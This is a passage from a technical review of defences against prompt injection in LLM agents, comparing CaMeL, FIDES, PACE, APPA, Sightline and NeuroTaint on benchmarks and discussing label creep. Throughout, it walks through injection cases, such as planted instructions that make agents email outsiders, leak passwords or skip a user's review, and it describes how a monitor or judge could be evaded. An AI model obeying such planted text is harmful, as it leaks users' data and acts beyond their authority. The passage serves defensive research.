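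The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data.

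On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. CaMeL ran without any policies, so these results come from the fixed plan alone. The 0.2% probably understates the risk from the gap between agents, because an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

### From research to products: Microsoft's Agent Framework

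FIDES has been an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. If the model follows them and reads the file, the contents carry the label "private". The comment tool accepts only public data, so the middleware, a layer of code between the model and the tools, blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

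By default, the framework also hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. Developers can turn this off and rely on the check alone, which is simpler to debug and avoids running a second model.

Agents under information-flow control depend on human approval for a good part of the tasks they can complete. *Flowsh* (2026) applies this control to an agent's command line. The agent completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks with approvals, but 58.8% when the system blocked every violation. The difference was smaller on command-line tasks, where it completed 67.8% with approvals and 61.8% without them.

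### PACE and the 2026 tests

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before each tool call. Besides checking where the data came from, it checks whether the user's request authorized the call's effects.

For the first question, PACE builds a graph of the data and tool calls so far, including the proposed call. It then looks for the minimum-weight cut between any untrusted or protected source and an unsafe effect. This applies the idea of a cut set in an attack graph to a single run. Only the pending call's links can be cut, because earlier calls have already happened. For the second question, PACE turns the authenticated request into a list of permitted operations, targets and limits, and compares each effect of the call with that list. If the user asked for an email to the accountant, that email is permitted even if the context contains an untrusted passage, but an additional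 recipient is not.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on 1,167 cases, turning its parts on and off. On the AgentDojo cases, with Qwen-3.8-27B, the data-flow check and the authority check each stopped every attack on their own. But the data-flow check alone cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check alone left it at 64.6%. This is evidence that where data came from is a poor basis for blocking tool calls unless the system also checks what the user asked for.

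The authority check by itself, however, would not refuse an attack whose goal falls within the user's authority. Li and colleagues compared 629 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks and found that the attacker's goal exceeded the user's authority in 375 of them, or about 60%. Their strongest test used an attacking program that revised its text after each failure. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, but all 30 targets came from the 60% of pairs where the attacker's goal exceeded the user's authority.

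PACE's formal guarantees apply to a stricter configuration than the one in the experiments. In the tested version, the authority check can still allow a call that the data-flow check blocked. The proofs cover only flows that the graph represents, and the text matching that helps find copied secrets misses paraphrases and translations. Li and colleagues don't claim noninterference for either version.

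They also ran CaMeL and FIDES on current models. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed:

| Benchmark and model | No defence | Earlier defence | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | CaMeL: 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6-Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | CaMeL: 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |
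| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.5% / 74.8% | CaMeL: 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 73.6% |
| WASP, Qwen-3.8-27B | 19.1% / 78.6% | FIDES: 40.5% / 0.0% | 7.1% / 92.9% |
| WASP, GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.8% / 86.9% | FIDES: 23.8% / 59.5% | 0.0% / 95.2% |

AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and WASP tests agents that use websites. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is plausible, because CaMeL writes its program in advance, which is a bad fit for tasks where each step depends on what the last one found.

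The attack rates that Li and colleagues report are harder to believe. They give 36.1% for CaMeL and 100% with no defence, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 0.2% and 12.9%, although the models and attacks differed. Li and colleagues adapted FIDES to WASP themselves, and it did worse there than no defence. A correct policy on the actions that WASP scores should have kept the attack rate near zero, so either the adapted version's labels and policies missed those actions or the scorer counted blocked attempts. Li and colleagues published no result for FIDES on AgentDojo, where its developers had tested it. Their tables also contain at least one copying error, since a row for CaMeL on another benchmark repeats the figures of an unrelated defence. I would use the comparison as evidence that results depend heavily on the set-up, not as a ranking.

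### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the language model?

Shim, Karim and colleagues claimed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) that the LLM performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, and that an attacker can therefore bypass it by confusing the model. If this were true, FIDES would be little more secure than a carefully worded prompt.

Shim and colleagues' description of where FIDES enforces its policy is wrong, because it contradicts the design that Costa and colleagues published. In that design, the planning loop evaluates the policy on the labels of a proposed call and stops if the policy fails, without involving the model. Microsoft's version does the same in middleware, and *APPA* (2026), a paper on a competing design, also describes FIDES as gating tool calls deterministically. Shim and colleagues have no experimental evidence for their claim, since they didn't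 run FIDES, which targets a different problem and didn't fit their benchmark.

Their attacks involve no injected instructions, only an outsider who makes ordinary-looking requests, so it is fair to ask whether FIDES would stop them. In one, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, and the agent writes private information there. FIDES would block this if the information's label lists its permitted readers, the outsider isn't among them, and the outsider's request is labelled untrusted. But if the harness labelled the request as a message from the user, a policy that permits disclosure in a trusted context would allow the agent to write the information there.

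Another attack gives the agent a mixture of true and false records on a shared page and asks it to delete the false ones. The deletions reveal which records are true, even though the agent writes nothing. FIDES could block them if its policy treated deleting a record as sending information to everyone who can see the page. In the AgentDojo tests, though, the policy for deleting a file checked only integrity. Both attacks would exploit weaknesses in the labels and policies, without needing to confuse the model.

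FLOWSEAL, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, gives a language model a larger role. Code intercepts every outgoing call, but when the recipient is unknown and the data may be private, a separate LLM decides whether the content is safe to release. That model never sees the conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate. Leak rates stayed between 0% and 3.3%. The proof that FLOWSEAL keeps data confidential holds except when that model makes a mistake.

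### Who writes the labels, policies and tool descriptions?

A deterministic check gives the same answer for the same labels, even when the labels are wrong. Microsoft's framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the developer forgot to label search_docs in the mail assistant, the planted sentence would enter the context as trusted text, and the integrity policy would not block the email. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone had labelled every source.

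Even when data has labels, they are often guesses. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They also suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The classifier can be wrong, so this would bring back some of the uncertainty the labels were supposed to remove.

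Someone also has to choose a policy for each tool. For AgentDojo, the researchers assigned policies to 27 tools. Calls to five of them, including the one for sending email, needed to satisfy only one of the two policies. Calls to 21 others had to satisfy the integrity policy, and calls to the tool for adding participants to a calendar event had to satisfy both. A mail assistant with the same settings would send the unreviewed draft.

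Tool descriptions are the least obvious dependency. FIDES relies on them being trustworthy, which is reasonable when the company writes its own tools but less so when it installs them from a public marketplace. Li and colleagues give the example of a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. Its description could be harmless, with an instruction to use a fixed template, or malicious, with an instruction to include a password from the context. A code review would not show which, because the code is the same in both cases.

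FIDES could label a third-party tool description as untrusted, but this would make every response untrusted from the first step. The model receives the descriptions of all available tools with every query, and the planning loop includes their labels in the join.

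## Why do security labels spread until useful actions are blocked?

Even if every tool description is trusted, an agent's context collects restrictive labels as the agent reads, until the harness blocks harmless actions along with dangerous ones. Security researchers call this label creep.

Suppose the user gives the mail assistant several unrelated jobs in one session. The people involved are the user, the accountant, the supplier and a colleague. The harness follows the rule that Costa and colleagues chose for send_email, which permits an email if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read everything in the context.

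| Event | Label of the context afterwards | Who can still receive email |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Trusted; anyone may read | Anyone |
| Assistant reads the billing document | Untrusted; user, accountant, supplier | User, accountant, supplier |
| Assistant reads the invoices | Untrusted; user, accountant | User, accountant |
| Assistant reads the user's salary letter | Untrusted; user | User |

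After the second event, the user asks the assistant to email the colleague that a meeting has moved to three o'clock. The email contains nothing from the billing document, but the harness blocks it because the proposed call carries the label of the whole context. After the third event, the harness also blocks a thank-you note to the supplier, which it would have allowed a few minutes earlier. Under a strict integrity policy, it would have blocked every email from the second event on.

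### Why reading more never clears a block

The collapse result in *APPA*, a paper on helping agents recover when information-flow control blocks them, gives the label of a context after any number of reads. If the context starts with label L₀ and the agent reads items labelled a₁ to aₙ, the final label is:

L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ a₂ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

When an agent reads several items, the permitted readers are those on every item's list, and the trust level is the lowest of any item. The order and number of reads don't matter, so one untrusted paragraph has the same effect as a hundred. The paper writes this rule as a meet instead of a join because it orders labels the other way round.

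Each change to a context's label removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level, so the label can only change a limited number of times. With four people and two trust levels, the limit is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. In the table, the only change still possible after three reads is removing the user as a reader.

This also means that further reading can't unblock an email. If a recipient is missing from the list of readers, reading more can remove other names from the list but can't add any. If the user asked the assistant to check the billing document against a signed contract in a trusted folder, a person would then have more confidence in the payment terms, but the context would still be untrusted.

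An agent that drops a security label when it moves on to another job may leak the secret that the label protects. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains why this is unsafe in ordinary programs. Suppose a program sets a public variable to 1 only if a secret number is odd. When the number is even, the program skips the assignment and a monitor has nothing to check, but anyone who sees the unchanged variable learns that the number is even. A monitor that observes only one run therefore has to treat everything after the branch as secret. The paper concludes that this spread of labels, known as label creep, made such run-time labelling "too restrictive to be generally useful".

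They preferred to analyse the program before it ran. A compiler can inspect both branches, establish that a later statement runs either way, and restore that statement's old label. An LLM has no branches for a compiler to inspect. The billing document almost certainly had no effect on the email about the meeting, but the harness cannot prove it. Costa and colleagues accept that labelling each response with the labels of all its inputs is sound but may be overly conservative.

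### How much work an agent loses

The experiments in *Flowsh* used nearly the same rule as the mail assistant, so they show where such a rule blocks useful actions. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Sol attempted 17 office and research tasks three times each, both with an ideal approver who allowed every legitimate action and with no approver.

| Data the task needs | Completed with approvals | Completed without approvals |
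|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Both untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 (78%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |

All the failures are in the last row, which is also the largest group. Much useful office work combines an outsider's document with the company's own data, as in the invoice overview. But not every failure is necessarily a false alarm, because some of the blocked calls may have carried confidential data to an outside service for a legitimate reason that only a person could confirm.

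Coarser labels block more useful actions. A simpler system, run for comparison, marked the output of every file or shell command as untrusted and confidential. Without approvals, it completed 35.3% of the office tasks and 21.3% of a set of command-line tasks. Flowsh, which combines only the labels of the files and websites a command accessed, completed 58.8% of the office tasks and 61.8% of the command-line tasks. It still gives each command a single label, so if a command writes a file and then opens a secret one, the first file can also be marked as secret.

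Human approval can let blocked work continue, but people tire of giving it. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approve roughly 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. With approvals, Flowsh and the simpler system completed the same number of command-line tasks, but Flowsh needed 0.4 requests per completed task, compared with 9.4 for the simpler system. The experiment used an ideal approver that never tired, so the practical benefit of fewer requests is still unmeasured.

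### Can the arrangement of agents limit the spread?

Dividing a task among several agents gives each its own context, so a label spreads from one agent to another only when they exchange data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a simulator with no language model.

They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. They assigned the calls at random to five agents and marked some of the calls as sources of sensitive data. Any agent that received sensitive data kept the high label permanently. The agents were connected in one of several ways:

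- In a mesh, every agent has a direct link to every other.
- In a ring, each agent has two neighbours.
- In a star, an extra agent in the middle passes on all the messages.
- In a hierarchy, two managers and a supervisor pass them on.
- Five random networks have different numbers of links.

Utility loss is the share of the 20 calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a high label. To separate the network's effect from the task's, Gregory and colleagues compared each network with an ideal one that links exactly the agents that need each other's results for the task.

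With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh matched the ideal network. In a task of 20 calls, 5 points is one call. The four sensitive calls themselves account for 20 points, which no network can avoid losing.

Across the nine fixed networks, denser networks tended to lose less utility: the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. In a dense network, data can go straight to the agent that needs it instead of passing through others that then carry its label. Nine networks is a small sample, and the direction of the result is unsurprising because the simulator's rules make agents pick up labels from whatever they pass on.

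Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 lowered the loss because each context held less, but it also raised the number of links to monitor in a mesh from 10 to 190. Sparser random networks performed nearly as well as the mesh with far fewer links. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all banking, also reduced the loss in every network, though it widened the gap between most networks and the ideal.

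A simulator without a model cannot show how many tasks an agent would fail. It counts every call under a high label as a loss, although a real policy would still let the mail assistant search its documents or email the accountant. A real model could also change its plan after a block, or make more mistakes when it has to coordinate 20 agents. The more dependable result is that even the ideal network loses calls, because some steps need the sensitive data. Splitting the mail assistant into a reader and a sender would unblock the email about the meeting, but an email that quotes the payment terms would still make the sender untrusted.

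FIDES's hidden variables apply the same kind of isolation within a single agent, and they have the same limit when the next step depends on the data's content.

### Dropping the labels of inputs that made no difference

If the billing document had no effect on the email about the meeting, the email doesn't need the document's label. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to act on this without having to trust an estimate of influence:

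1. The model answers with its full context.
2. The system takes out the inputs with restrictive labels and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the system runs the model again without those inputs.
4. It discards the first answer and returns the second, with a label based only on the inputs that remain.

The estimate in step 2 can be wrong, and an attacker may have manipulated it, but the model wrote the second answer without the excluded inputs. An error therefore reduces the answer's quality rather than its security. A small implicit flow remains, because the untrusted document can still affect whether the system excludes it.

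For the mail assistant, the second run would produce the same email about the meeting, so the harness could send it. The method would also help against the planted instruction to send invoices without showing a draft, because the model would be unlikely to skip the draft if it hadn't seen the document. The call would then stay untrusted, and a strict integrity policy would block it.

The method's main drawback is that it needs extra runs of the model. With only two labels, there is one reduced context to try, but if every document has its own label, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The answers can also get worse. In a test on pairs of news articles, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 found a less restrictive label in 57% of the cases where one was possible, or 50% with a realistic search engine. It dropped an input that the answer needed in 23% of those improvements,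 or 30% with the search engine. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so these rates are a poor guide to what the method would achieve today.

### Sightline and the price of a miss

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second run. It measures how strongly each of the model's attention heads reads an input. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text as it generates each token. A classifier trained on labelled examples then classifies the input as used in the output or merely read. This adds about 2% to the generation time, and the tool can also analyse calls after they have been made.

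Xu, Li and colleagues proved that, to first order, an input can affect a model's output only through attention. They also proved that a model can attend heavily to an input without using it, and that an input it barely attends to can still determine the output. No threshold on attention can therefore identify which inputs the model used without risk of error.

Sightline instead limits how often it makes the dangerous error of removing the label from an input that did affect the output. The researchers used cases with known answers to set a threshold at which the tool would miss no more than a given share of true flows. A limit of zero would keep every label, as the conservative rule does, while a higher limit unblocks more work but leaves more real influence unlabelled.

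On 120 tool calls from recorded runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, which consists of labels that came from inputs with no effect on the call. The best of seven competing methods removed 38.3%. Sightline's miss rate was 3.9%, within the limit of 5%. Under an integrity policy like that of FIDES, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through.

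A single untrusted label is enough to block a call, so removing half the surplus labels doesn't free half the blocked calls. If a context holds three irrelevant untrusted documents and Sightline independently clears each with a probability of one half, it frees only one call in eight. The experiment replayed recorded calls, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would have finished. Simpler applications may also have fewer surplus labels to remove. In LLM calls from open-source programs, only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output.

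With correct labels, the conservative rule marks every call that untrusted data influences. Sightline can miss some of these flows, and it guarantees only that the miss rate stays below the limit on average, provided that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. At a miss rate of 3.9%, an assistant that handled 25 tasks a day, each with one true flow, would miss about one flow a day. Most of those misses would be harmless, because most documents contain no attack.

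However, an attacker doesn't choose documents at random. Someone who knew about Sightline could look for wording that influences the model while drawing little of its attention, and the average would no longer apply. The result of zero out of 34 is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the calls were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

Combining the two methods would avoid this weakness. A harness could use Sightline to choose which inputs to leave out, then run the model again without them, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. If Sightline missed an input that mattered, the answer would suffer but the guarantee would still hold. This would take one extra run for each call the harness tries to unblock, which seems worthwhile for an email but perhaps not for every search.

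### APPA's ways around a block

APPA keeps the conservative labels and gives the agent approved ways to continue after a block. Before each tool call, it works out the label the context would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, since the label before the call would still permit the email. If the call fails the check, APPA tells the agent which of these routes the company's policy offers:

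- A person or a fixed rule can approve that exact call. The context keeps its label, and the approval doesn't extend to any later call.
- A trusted program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can complete a missing prerequisite, such as an entry in a log.
- If the problem is that reading something would restrict the context, the agent can read it in a child branch.

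A child branch is a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the parent's conversation and label. What the branch reads restricts only its own label. The parent can fix the form of the answer in advance, such as a whole number between 0 and 90 or a choice from a short list, but the form can't be free text. The harness checks the form, returns the value and discards the branch's conversation.

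To answer the question about payment terms, the mail assistant could open a branch that reads the billing document and returns only the number of days. The planted sentence is discarded with the branch, so the main context stays trusted and the assistant can still email the colleague about the meeting. The outsider could still change 30 days to 60. APPA treats the returned number as trusted only if the company has decided to accept that risk, which makes this a limited endorsement. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

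The developers tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 longer office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64–77% of the tasks, 14 to 28 percentage points less than the same models without a defence. On Bench-Corp, it completed 87–91%, about as many as agents without enforcement. Against those agents, 26–45% of attacks succeeded.

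The clearest evidence on label creep comes from tests on Bench-Corp that switched off parts of APPA without changing the policy. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% when a block came with no recovery plan, and no attack succeeded in either case. The recovery routes were therefore responsible for more than half of the completed work. The size of the effect is probably specific to Bench-Corp, because the developers wrote its tasks to exercise these mechanisms.

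The same caution applies to the developers' comparison with FIDES, which completed 36–46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let 26–35% of attacks succeed. The developers configured FIDES themselves, and its policies didn't include several rules that the tasks test, such as allowing only one exact recipient.

AgentDojo was left out partly because its tasks usually end with the action the agent takes after reading untrusted content. An agent with no work left is unaffected when its context becomes untrusted, so AgentDojo is likely to understate how much label creep would hinder an assistant that people use all day.

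## Can untrusted influence be traced through a model's rewriting and decisions?

A label shows that untrusted text was in the context when the agent acted, but not whether the text affected the action. If an agent sends a harmful email, the company running it wants to know which document, if any, caused it. NeuroTaint, published by Cai and colleagues in April 2026, tries to identify the cause from the agent's log after the run. Unlike Sightline, it doesn't need access to the model's attention.

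### Where ordinary taint tracking loses the trail

In a conventional program, taint tracking follows data through storage locations. TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, marks variables that hold private data. When a program copies a marked variable or computes a new value from it, TaintDroid marks the result too. It can do this because each instruction specifies its inputs.

If a tracker followed the arithmetic inside a language model in the same way, every mark would reach every token the model generates, because each token depends on the whole context. Marking every token this way is the conservative rule that causes label creep. The alternative is to search the output for the marked text, which fails when the model rewords the text or acts on it without repeating it.

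### Three flows and a test for influence

Cai and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. Suppose step *i* calls a source and a later step *j* calls a sink. They define copying, implicit influence and delayed reuse formally, as three kinds of flow between the two:

- **Explicit content propagation:** a fragment of the source's result is in the sink's arguments, either word for word or recoverable from their meaning.
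- **Implicit control influence:** no such fragment is in the arguments, but the result affects whether the agent calls a sink, or which one.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the two steps are in different sessions or have persistent memory between them, and at least one step in between uses that memory.

The test for implicit influence is counterfactual. Let Π be the actual run and Π′ the run in which neutral text replaces the source's result. The source had an influence if

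tool_j ∉ Π′ or args_j(Π′) ≠ args_j(Π)

This means that without the source, the agent either doesn't make the call or makes it with different arguments. For the mail assistant's unreviewed draft, Π contains a call to send_email, while in Π′ the assistant shows the user the draft first.

Taken literally, this test treats Π′ as one definite run. But two runs on identical inputs can produce different emails, and the second condition would count that as influence. Comparing probabilities avoids the problem:

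effect = Pr(call | source present) − Pr(call | source neutralized)

Suppose the assistant skips the draft in 70% of runs with the planted text and 10% of runs without it. The text's effect is then 60 percentage points. If the assistant skips the draft in 70% of runs either way, the text has no effect, but a single rerun without it would still differ from the log 30% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns the agent many times and reports a range of uncertainty. One of the tool's operations changes only the random draw, which shows how much the outcome varies by chance.

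### From the log to a reworded passage

NeuroTaint first turns the log into a provenance graph. Each tool call becomes a node that records its arguments, its session and the sources whose content reached it. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with the entry and restores them when the agent retrieves it. The graph therefore still connects Friday's recall_notes call to Monday's billing document. *MemLineage* points out that these labels have no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could change them.

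Retrieving a tainted note doesn't raise an alarm. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink and then compares the call's arguments with every source connected to it, starting with the cheapest check:

| Check | What it compares | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | A unique code that NeuroTaint adds to the source's result | The code appears in an argument |
| Shared string | The longest sequence of characters common to both, divided by the length of the shorter text | 0.15 or more |
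| Similar meaning | Vectors representing the whole source and the argument | Similarity of 0.60, or 0.85 for content from a document store or memory |
| Similar fragment | The same comparison for chunks of a few sentences | Similarity of 0.60, with coverage of at least 0.10 |

The marker has to go into the source's result while the agent is running, although the rest of the audit happens afterwards.

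In the paper's reworded case, a web page contains an instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in an analyst's style. The agent summarizes the page and then writes the memo. No exact string survives, but the memo describes the same diagnosis and treatment, so the third check fires. The fourth check is for cases where the note is one paragraph on a long page about other things, because the page's vector would then mostly represent those other things.

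The mail assistant's extra recipient is easier to trace, because the outsider's whole address is in the billing document and scores 1 on the string check. The same check would catch Cai and colleagues' example of the third one. In that example, the planted instruction and the reworded email share the attacker's address, which is about 20 of the 57 characters in the shorter text, so the score is at least 0.35, more than twice the threshold.

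The string threshold is so low that a 20-character email address reaches it just by sharing ".com" with a web page. NeuroTaint raised few false alarms in its tests, so the program is probably stricter than the published formula.

### The redirected tool

If no content check fires, NeuroTaint runs a causal check. It replaces the source's result with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. An LLM judge then decides whether the agent would still make the call. If not, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence.

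Cai and colleagues use the example of the poisoned search result that diverts an agent's research to a collection address. If the agent no longer calls the upload tool when the search result is removed, the result must have caused the call. But the agent copied the address into the call, so under the published formula the string check would return 1 and the causal check would never run. The unreviewed draft would be a clearer test of the causal check.

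The order of the checks can also hide the more serious flow. If the draft quoted the supplier's payment terms, a content check would trigger and NeuroTaint would report a harmless-looking copy. It would not then check whether the same document had made the assistant skip the user's review.

### The results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, an attacker's content is supposed to reach or influence a sink. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, five times per scenario, and the majority result counted. The last column is plain arithmetic, added for comparison:

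| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline | Flagging every scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 | 200 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 | 200 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.667 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of flows that are detected, and F1 combines the two. The FIDES baseline scores lower than a detector that always raises an alarm, so beating it is weak evidence that a method works well.

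Recall also varied with the kind of evidence needed to find the flow:

| Evidence needed | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared string | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar fragment | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Causal check | 40 | 37 | 17 |

The paper calls these figures an ablation, but it reports no run of the tool with one check removed, which a true ablation would require. If removing the causal check lost all 37 of its flows, recall would fall from 93.5% to 75%. The loss could be smaller, because other checks might catch some of those flows.

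Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the agent's output only shared a topic with the source. NeuroTaint flagged every such scenario. These scenarios made up only 7% of the harmless half of TaintBench, but they are common in office work, where people often read a document and then write about its subject. If they had made up half of the harmless scenarios, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.65. A second review by Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms and 8 of the 187 correct alarms, but its prompt told it to treat the benchmark's test markers as dangerous.

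In the NeuroTaint paper, "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these are the policies for the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm on them than on the attacks. A company couldn't set thresholds this way, because it wouldn't know in advance which runs are harmless.

The labels are another weakness. Two of the researchers reviewed the scenario designs and some of the logs, then decided whether each source should count as having reached or influenced the sink. The paper doesn't report checking these labels by removing the source and rerunning the agent. A scenario is also still labelled positive even if the agent resists the attack. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%, and the published figures don't separate attacks that failed from flows that NeuroTaint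 missed.

On two benchmarks that other researchers built, NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline were nearly tied. They scored 0.994 and 0.993 on the standard version of InjecAgent, 1.000 and 0.999 on its harder version, and 0.760 each on the part of ToolEmu that involves injected content. Both benchmarks label unsafe actions, so a tool can do well without identifying the source. The scores suggest that NeuroTaint works outside TaintBench, but they provide almost no evidence that it works better than a simple path check.

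The audit added 0.25 seconds per run on average, and each query to the judge took 457 tokens. If each query contained both versions of the history, as the prompt implies, each version was at most about 230 tokens long. Auditing a real session would probably take much more time and many more tokens.

### Was FIDES a fair baseline?

Cai and colleagues used FIDES as a detector that treats a known path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, but Costa and colleagues designed it to block actions. Its integrity policy would stop the redirected upload because the poisoned search result was in the context, without establishing whether the result had caused the call. Cai and colleagues count this case as a miss for FIDES.

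With correct labels, this policy would stop every redirected call to a consequential tool within a session, along with many harmless ones. As a detector, it should therefore have high recall and low precision, but the baseline's recall was only 54%. The baseline raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios on Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, probably because the researchers' version didn't recognize those frameworks' tools. Without those four frameworks, its F1 rises to 0.58, while NeuroTaint's stays at 0.93.

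The TaintBench result therefore doesn't show that NeuroTaint protects an agent better than FIDES. NeuroTaint can identify a likely source after an incident, which FIDES's labels alone may not do, but the email has already been sent by then.

### Does the causal check rerun the agent?

The formal definition requires a second run, and in one example Cai and colleagues write that NeuroTaint "re-queries the agent". Under the published prompt, however, an LLM judge reads the two contexts and answers yes or no, with a confidence score, on whether the agent would "still invoke" the sink with those arguments. Nothing in the published procedure restarts the agent, so the causal check relies on the judge's prediction of what the agent would do.

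*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, explains that reading a log cannot establish this kind of dependence. A model's written reasoning cannot establish it either, because it may leave out a source that affected the decision. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) would require an actual rerun or an estimator validated against reruns, and NeuroTaint's judge has not been validated this way.

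Other evidence suggests that such predictions carry some information but are often wrong. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, 2026) removed parts of a prompt one at a time, ran a model ten times on each version, and asked other models to predict how much each removal would change the answer. When GPT-5.4 predicted the effects on the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.417, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For Claude Opus 4.6's predictions about the same model, it was 0.522.

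A planted instruction may be easier to judge than an ordinary part of a prompt. In a separate test on another model, Levy and colleagues added a hint to the prompt and asked the readers to predict whether removing it would change the answer. The correlations were 0.668 and 0.768. Neither test involved tool calls.

The judge's confidence is also self-reported. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the call would disappear in 90% of reruns, and nobody has published a comparison of these scores with actual reruns. NeuroTaint still uses the scores to decide which of several sources to report. The judge also sees the attacker's text in the original history, so that text could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

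### When two sources share the blame

NeuroTaint tests one source at a time, which can give the wrong result even if the judge is always right. Suppose that on Friday the mail assistant recalls its poisoned note and also searches the billing document again. Both contain the instruction to skip the draft. If either is removed, the other still causes the harmful call, so each test finds no influence and NeuroTaint reports nothing.

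The opposite problem arises when two sources are harmful only together. For example, one document could say that invoices follow the company's urgent procedure, while another says that urgent mail needs no draft. Removing either document prevents the call, so each appears fully responsible. Cai and colleagues report both sources in such cases.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the effect more sensibly. They average how much each source adds over every order in which the sources could enter the context:

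| Situation | Effect of removing A alone | Effect of removing B alone | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ each |
| Both sources are necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ each |

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three agents contribute the same perfect answer and removing any one of them makes no difference. Duplicates are also common in document searches. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a keyword search returned both the original page and a copy in its top five results for half of the questions whose answer also appeared on another page.

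The number of reruns needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of sources. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, and each would need several reruns, so Shah estimates the values from a sample. An analyst could start with fewer reruns by neutralizing all the untrusted sources together, then test smaller groups if the call disappears.

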